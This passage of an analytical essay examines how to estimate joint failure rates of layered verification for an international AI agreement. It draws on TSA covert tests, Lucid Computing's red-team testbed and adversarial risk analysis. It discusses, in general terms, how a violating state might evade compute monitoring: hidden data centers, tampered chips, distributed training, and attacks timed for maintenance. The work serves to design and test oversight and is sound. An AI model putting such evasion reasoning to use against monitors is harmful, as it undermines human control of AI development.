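The only failure rates for the undercover tests of TSA airport screening are unofficial. IFSEC Global, a trade publication, gives a rate of 95% for the 2015 tests. *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports* (Kerley and Cook, 2017) quotes an unnamed source who said that screening failed more than half the time in the 2017 tests, and who answered "You are in the ballpark" when asked whether the rate was 80%.

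Neither report gives the number of attempts. An 80% failure rate would have a 95% confidence interval of 44% to 97% if it came from ten attempts, and 71% to 87% if it came from 100. The apparent improvement from 95% to 80% could also reflect differences in the airports, weapons and methods of concealment used in the tests.

Even exact figures would give only the overall failure rate, and a checkpoint may not have two redundant layers to compare. A scanner flags a suspicious object and a screener then has to find and identify it, so an error at either step can let a weapon through. An 80% failure rate could mean that the scanner missed most of the weapons, that the screeners did, or some mixture of the two.

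Roth gave another possible explanation for the 2015 results: "We found layers of security simply missing" (The Washington Times, 2015). A missing layer raises the overall failure rate even if the remaining layers fail independently. To distinguish missing layers from dependence, analysts would need to know which layers were working in each test.

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs the checkpoints, also conducts its own covert tests. Auditors from the Government Accountability Office (GAO) observed 26 of them. GAO concluded in *Aviation Security* that TSA had become better at running the tests, but that a new process for fixing the vulnerabilities was not fully working. GAO also found that TSA had made only limited efforts to analyze the results. TSA might therefore already have better, unexamined data on how layers fail together.

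### Lucid Computing's testbed for AI verification

The closest equivalent for AI is a testbed that the startup Lucid Computing is building and operating at a government-funded research institute in Europe. Lucid's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a plan to add verification equipment to two servers, each with eight Nvidia H100 AI chips, while the servers continue to run the institute's normal work. A red team will then try to defeat the equipment.

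The first version is meant to verify three claims:

- where the chips are, using an identity anchored in the server's hardware
- how the chips are used, by comparing a signed list of declared jobs with measurements of power and network traffic
- which AI model is loaded, using protected areas of the processors that can produce signed evidence of what they are running

Lucid builds the system and fixes its flaws, while the institute controls the tests and writes the test plan without showing it to Lucid in advance. Before testing begins, they agree on a publication protocol that requires them to publish negative results too. These rules prevent some of the worst biases in exercise design, such as a developer choosing easy attacks or withholding embarrassing results.

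Lucid has set four acceptance targets. The system should estimate computation from power use to within 10%, detect an unauthorized change in the chips' location, and detect network traffic above approved limits. Lucid should also fix every high- or critical-severity vulnerability that the tests uncover.

The first three targets concern the performance of individual mechanisms, and the fourth concerns flaws. None concerns dependence, so the system could meet all four whether its power and network checks tend to miss the same hidden jobs or different ones.

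The testbed could still produce evidence of dependence if the institute used clear-box recording. The claim about how the chips are used is the most promising, because power and network measurements might each reveal an undeclared job. The first version relies mainly on one mechanism for each of the other two claims, so there may be no second layer to compare.

Analysts would also have to model the mechanisms' shared parts directly. One module both anchors the server's identity and signs its power readings, and a single device compares all the evidence with the declared jobs. Lucid says the overlapping protections avoid relying on a single root of trust, but a flaw in the module or the device could affect several checks at once.

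Fixing flaws during the tests also complicates the results. If the red team evades both checks in an early attack and Lucid then repairs the cause, that result no longer describes the current system. The institute would need to record which version each attack targeted. Analysts could use the earlier results to see how often new designs share weaknesses, but they couldn't simply add them to results for the repaired version.

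Sixteen chips is also far fewer than the thousands that an international agreement would cover. Lucid acknowledges that it has not solved how to scale up, that the system cannot detect work on undeclared chips, and that this is "not a treaty-grade verification stack". The testbed does not include whistleblowers, interviews or national intelligence, so it could not show how often these miss the same violations as the technical layers.

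### How far adversarial testing has come

Amodo, a hardware engineering firm that builds verification equipment, publishes a progress report on the field called the Verification SitRep. According to Lucid, the report rates adversarial validation among the least developed areas. It finds significant progress on the algorithms for checking AI work by recomputation, which means rerunning a sample of the work to see whether the results match. But it rates the security of the recomputation servers, the installation of network taps, and physical security and audits as "not on track", and red teaming of recomputation had not started.

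Amodo and Lucid both build this technology and would benefit from more investment in testing it, but their view fits what other researchers report. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya proposes a system based largely on network taps and recomputation. Cankaya hopes red teams will find flaws in the design on paper before a prototype is ready for the laboratory. The paper leaves open whether a red team could run undeclared work on the monitored chips at a significant scale and get the results out.

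In May 2026, more than 100 researchers and engineers met at a workshop on AI verification hosted by FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety. Its call for contributions, *Workshop on Assurance and Verification of AI Development (AViD)*, asked how to evaluate verification mechanisms against an adversary. According to the hosts' summary, *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), many of the approaches are not yet ready to deploy at scale, and meaningful assurance will probably require combining methods with different failure modes. The summary gives no test results on how much those failure modes differ in practice.

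Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, from mid-2026, also recommends combining technical methods with intelligence, whistleblowers and audits. At that time, Amodo was building a pilot recomputation system and Lucid's testbed was already running. Lucid aims to have a red team test key components within 18 months. Web searches up to early December 2026 found no published results from the testbed and no other public set of joint campaigns against AI verification layers.

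## Do the estimates apply to a state that chooses its own attack?

A violator chooses how to attack, so red-team results are a sample of its attacks only if the red teams choose them as it would. By contrast, engineers can treat a pump's past failures as a sample of its future ones because the same process produces both.

Suppose a state could break an agreement by building a hidden data center, tampering with declared chips or spreading training over consumer devices. Red teams evade both layers in 1%, 2% and 30% of campaigns on these routes, respectively. Teams that pick a route at random would succeed 11% of the time, the average of the three rates. A state that knows the rates would use consumer devices and succeed 30% of the time.

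The choice of route also changes the dependence between the layers, just as the mix of skilled and less skilled teams does. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, write the probability that two defenses, A and B, both miss an attack as

Σ P(x) θA(x) θB(x) = QA QB + cov(θA, θB).

Here P(x) is the probability that the attacker chooses attack x, and θA(x) and θB(x) are the probabilities that A and B miss it. QA and QB are the average miss rates. The covariance is positive if the attacks that A tends to miss are also the ones B tends to miss. The formula assumes that for any one attack the two misses are independent. These invented miss rates would produce the three joint evasion rates:

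| Route | A misses | B misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden data center | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Tampered chips | 10% | 20% | 2% |
| Consumer devices | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| Random choice of route | 26.7% | 26.7% | 11% |

If the state chooses its route at random, independent layers would both miss 7.1% of attacks, so the observed 11% shows dependence. If it always uses consumer devices, one layer misses 60% of attacks, the other misses 50%, and both miss 30%. The layers are then independent, because 60% × 50% = 30%, but the joint evasion rate is almost three times the 11% seen with random routes.

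Littlewood and Strigini give a real example of defenses whose dependence varies with the attack. Thirteen root servers direct traffic on the internet, and any one of them can keep the service going. Physically destroying all 13 would take an attacker nearly 13 times the effort of destroying one. But if they all had the same software flaw, attacking all of them through it would take little more effort than attacking one.

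### The case against attack probabilities

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Department of Homeland Security began analyzing terrorism with probabilistic risk assessment, a method engineers had developed for reactor accidents. A common version multiplies the probability of an attack by its chance of success and its consequences. In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, Brown and Cox (2011) argue that this calculation is unjustified in general, because terrorists investigate their options before they choose.

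In their main example, everybody knows that attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B a 60% chance. A successful attack kills a million people, but the defender can reduce that to 100,000 for one of the attacks or to 200,000 for each of them. A defender using a conventional analysis predicts B and defends only against it, which saves an expected 540,000 lives, compared with 480,000 for defending against both.

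If the attacker can find out in advance whether B would work, then four times in ten it learns that B would fail and switches to A. Protecting against both then saves 576,000 lives, while concentrating on B still saves 540,000. The defender estimated the success rates correctly but was wrong about which attack the attacker would choose.

A state could do similar research by rehearsing against its own copies of the verification equipment. If it could learn in advance whether each of the three routes would work, and the routes succeeded or failed independently, its chance of finding at least one that works would be 1 − 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.70, or 32%. That is only slightly more than the 30% chance it would have by taking the best route without rehearsing, because that route was already much better than the others. With ten independent routes that each work 10% of the time, the same research would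 raise its chance from 10% to 65%.

Brown and Cox add that well-informed attackers may attack less often, since they drop plans that would fail. In their example, an attacker who can research both A and B attacks only 72% of the time, but every attack succeeds. An attacker who does no research always tries B and succeeds 60% of the time, so the well-informed attacker is the greater risk of the two. Brown and Cox describe the 72% as the lowest risk in the example, when it is only the lowest rate of attack. A verifier facing a state this well informed would catch no failed attempts, so a record without violations would be weak evidence of compliance.

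An attacker can also wait until the layers are weakest. If both layers miss 2% of attacks in eleven months of the year and 40% in the month when engineers service the equipment, campaigns run on random dates will give an average miss rate of about 5%, but a state that knows the schedule can attack in the month when the rate is 40%.

Records of past attacks can even rank two routes in the wrong order, as another of Brown and Cox's invented examples shows.

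| Attackers | Attack A succeeded | Attack B succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Route B works about twice as well as route A for both groups of attackers. A looks four times as dangerous only because the elite attackers nearly always chose it. Red-team organizers can prevent this error by assigning routes at random to teams of similar skill, which nobody can do with real attackers.

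Publishing an estimate can change what it describes. Brown and Cox imagine one attacker who avoids whatever the defender ranks as most likely, which makes the ranking wrong, and another who tries the attack that the defender rates most likely to succeed. A random ranking would predict the second attacker's choice as well as an expert one, because the attacker would follow either. A verifier that published joint evasion rates for each route would similarly help a violator choose the route most likely to succeed.

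### The case for using them anyway

Brown and Cox were responding to *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* by Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), which defends the method against criticism from the National Research Council, a US advisory body. The council had recommended models that treat terrorists as intelligent adversaries. Ezell and colleagues accept that terrorists adapt and that the probability of an attack is the hardest part to estimate, but they see every probability as conditional on what analysts currently know. They say analysts can estimate the risk under present defenses and reassess it when the defenses change. Analysts should show both figures, because they seldom know whether the attacker has noticed the change.

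The alternative to numbers is often vague language, which can also mislead. In 1951, US intelligence analysts called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". One senior analyst meant 65%, but the State Department had understood a much lower probability. When he asked the other authors what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

Ezell also objected that Brown and Cox's toy examples did not show that their methods would work at a realistic scale. In their reply, *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011), Brown and Cox say that one counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim, and that analysts who do not know what terrorists know cannot take account of it. They also dispute Ezell's use of a forecasting program that had a target of 80% accuracy. An evaluation found that simple models could come close to the target by relying on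 past outcomes, but would miss every new conflict. A forecast that a state will comply every year would likewise be accurate until the state cheated.

The counterexamples disprove the general claim, but they can't show how large the error is in a particular case. Much of the dispute is also about which attack an adversary will choose. Red teams can measure how often a given route works against a given set of layers without having to estimate that choice. Brown and Cox's points about research and patience still apply to this measurement, so organizers need to record what each team knew and when it attacked.

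Littlewood and Strigini make a more basic argument for probability. An attacker acts deliberately but is unsure about the system, and the system's owner is unsure what the attacker will do. Probability describes this uncertainty even if nothing about the attack is random. Using it also lets others check an expert's reasoning, and some conclusions, such as that one design is better than another, can hold over a wide range of estimates. Littlewood and Strigini concede, however, that statistical extrapolation is close to impossible for "one-off attacks by hostile governments". A secret violation of an AI agreement would be such an attack.

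### Modeling the violator's choice

In adversarial risk analysis, the defender tries to predict the attacker's choice instead of averaging over past ones. *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (Banks, Gallego and colleagues, 2020) divides the defender's uncertainty into three parts: what will happen once both sides have acted, what the attacker wants, believes and can do, and how the attacker makes decisions. The defender describes the attacker's possible goals and beliefs with probability distributions, draws one set of goals and beliefs from them, works out what an attacker with that set would do, and repeats this many times. The share of draws in which the attacker picks a route is the estimated probability of that route.

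Analysts can also mix several ways of deciding. For the three routes, they might think there is

- a 60% chance that the state knows the rates and uses consumer devices
- a 20% chance that it chooses at random
- a 20% chance that it tampers with chips because its engineers already know how.

The estimated joint evasion rate is then 0.6 × 30% + 0.2 × 11% + 0.2 × 2%, or 20.6%. If they raise the first probability to 90% and split the rest equally between the other two, the rate rises to 28%.

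The usual alternative, game theory, normally assumes that each side knows the other's goals and beliefs. *Insider threat modeling* (2019) cites this assumption as a main reason for developing adversarial risk analysis. Banks and colleagues also consider game theory too pessimistic, since opponents are often less ruthless or calculating than it assumes. *Detecting Ambiguity Aversion in Cyberattack Behavior to Inform Cognitive Defense Strategies* (2025) gives some support for this view, arguing that attackers on an unfamiliar network usually cannot know their odds. A state might likewise prefer a route it understands to one that would work more often.

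Banks and colleagues admit that the attacker's choice is the hardest quantity to obtain. *Adversarial Graph Traversal* (2026) reports that modeling the opponent gave an advantage in a designed experiment, using the example of a convoy crossing a city during an insurgency. Nobody can test the weights for a violator of an AI agreement this way until there are violations to compare them with.

Brown and Cox recommend listing every set of weights that fits what the defender knows and preparing for the worst of them, rather than choosing a single set. Analysts can similarly use a range of priors to get upper and lower estimates. A verifier that cannot rule out that the state knows the rates should plan for 30%. This seems the better default against a major state with years to prepare, although 30% would still be too low if the state had found a route that no red team tried.

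### After a repair

Once engineers repair a shared flaw that a campaign found, the campaign's result is out of date, and analysts have to decide how much it should still count. Under the NRC's two-component prior, Beta(0.469, 22.41), the mean rises from 2.05% to 6.2% if they count one shared-cause evasion in full and stays at 2.05% if they discard it.

Analysts can instead count it as a fraction, w, equal to the probability that the flaw has survived the repair. The mean is then

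(0.469 + w)/(22.88 + w).

| Probability that the flaw survives | Mean after one shared-cause evasion |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.05% |
| 20% | 2.9% |
| 50% | 4.1% |
| 100% | 6.2% |

When the repair works, this treats the campaign as if it had never happened. If the repair closes the flaw in only one layer, counting the campaign as a single miss would lower the mean to 1.96%, so finding a shared flaw would make the layers look slightly safer than before.

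Discarding old evidence has a precedent in the nuclear data. Ma and colleagues report that the starting year moved from 1980 to 1985, then to 1991 and finally to 1997, because the earlier years had many more common-cause failures. Dropping those years removed single failures as well as joint ones, and it did not always lower the estimate. When the period changed from 1985–2003 to 1991–2005, the prior mean of alpha-2 rose from 0.031 to 0.041.

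Deleting only the joint evasions whose underlying flaws engineers have repaired is much riskier. Suppose red teams find ten shared flaws and engineers repair them all. If analysts delete those ten campaigns but keep 20 single misses, the estimate falls to 1.1%, the same as if the red teams had never found a shared flaw. This procedure can never raise the estimate, however badly the layers perform.

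Repairs can also fail, for example by blocking the exact attack but not a variation of it. So the red team should try again and be free to change its method. If engineers think there is a 20% chance that the repair failed, and the attack works half the time when the flaw is still there, three unsuccessful attempts reduce that chance to 3%.

A state will respond to a successful repair by switching to its next-best route. If engineers close the consumer-device route completely, the state's chance of evading both layers falls from 30% to 2%. If the repair has a 20% chance of not working at all, and the state can find out whether it worked, the expected chance of evasion is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 30%, or 7.6%. The possibility of a failed repair accounts for 6 of those 7.6 percentage points.

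The flaws found so far also contain information about those nobody has found. Suppose 60 campaigns produce nine joint evasions with five different causes. One cause accounts for four of them, another for two, and the other three for one each. A standard estimate, due to the mathematicians Alan Turing and I. J. Good, puts the chance that the next campaign succeeds through a new cause at

causes seen exactly once/number of campaigns,

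which here is 3/60, or 5%. If many causes have appeared only once, there are probably others that have not appeared yet. Repairing all five causes would therefore reduce the joint evasion rate from 15% to about 5%, and not to zero. The true rate could be higher, because teams that had relied on the repaired flaws would look for others. The estimate also requires all 60 campaigns to test the same version, so organizers should finish a round of campaigns before making repairs.

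Littlewood and Strigini compare finding and fixing security holes to reliability growth in software, in which failures become rarer as engineers remove faults. Over several rounds, organizers could check whether each new shared cause takes more campaigns to find than the last. Gaps of 5, 12 and 30 campaigns between discoveries would be encouraging, unless the later teams were less skilled or had less time. Gaps of 8, 7 and 9 would suggest that many flaws remain.

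### Three ways to use the results

An average rate is useful for checking whether a new version of the layers does better than the last against the same mix of routes and teams. It is a poor basis for choosing between different systems. If one system has joint evasion rates of 1%, 2% and 30% on three routes, and another has 12% on all three, the first has the lower average, 11%. But an informed state would choose the first system's weakest route and succeed 30% of the time, compared with 12% against the second system.

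The average can also lead the parties to set penalties too low. Let G be what a state gains from an undetected violation and L what it loses if caught. A state that cares only about its expected gain will violate the agreement if

pG > (1 − p)L,

where p is its chance of evading every layer. If p were 11%, a penalty worth more than 12% of the gain would deter it. At 30%, the penalty has to exceed 43% of the gain.

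A conditional rate applies to a particular route, level of skill and amount of inside knowledge. For example, the organizers might report how often skilled teams with inside information evaded both layers when they used consumer devices. Each government could combine these rates with its own view of its rival's abilities, and the governments would not have to agree on those views. Conditional rates can help a government decide whether to sign an agreement, what penalties to demand and which route needs another layer.

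Estimating a separate rate for each route takes far more data than estimating an average. Three routes, each with and without inside knowledge, make six groups, so 60 campaigns provide only ten for each. If none of the ten produces a joint evasion, the upper limit on that group's rate is still 26%. The highest of several observed rates is also likely to be an overestimate. If ten routes all have a true rate of 10% and red teams run ten campaigns on each, the highest observed rate will average 26%. Organizers should run new campaigns on the route with the highest observed rate before reporting a rate for it.

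Separate tests of each layer can rule out some routes cheaply, because attacks cannot evade both layers more often than they evade the better one. In the table of three routes, this caps joint evasion at 10% for hidden data centers and tampered chips, but at 50% for consumer devices. Joint campaigns would therefore be most useful for consumer devices.

Deciding which kinds of violator to include is harder. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that a standard model for analyzing cyberattacks organizes evidence about intrusions and is less suited to adversaries who have not yet acted. Profiles of states that might violate an AI agreement will have to rest largely on intelligence and judgment.

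Listing shared causes without estimating rates requires no assumption about which route a state would choose. The parties could use the list to agree which flaws must be repaired before the agreement takes effect, or to negotiate access to a supplier that several layers depend on. The list also helps with what Littlewood and Strigini call "tailored diversity", choosing each new layer to be strong against the attacks most likely to get past the others.

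Baker and colleagues expect that states could circumvent the chip features, network taps and sensors until research on these tools has advanced substantially, whereas whistleblower programs and interviews need relatively little preparation. Negotiators can conclude from this, without any rates, that an agreement signed soon would depend mainly on the personnel layers.

A list of flaws cannot show whether the remaining risk is acceptable, or whether a flaw would help a violator once in three attempts or once in 300. Its length is a poor measure of safety, because more thorough red teams will produce longer lists. But a single flaw that defeats every layer could still justify delaying an agreement until engineers have fixed it.
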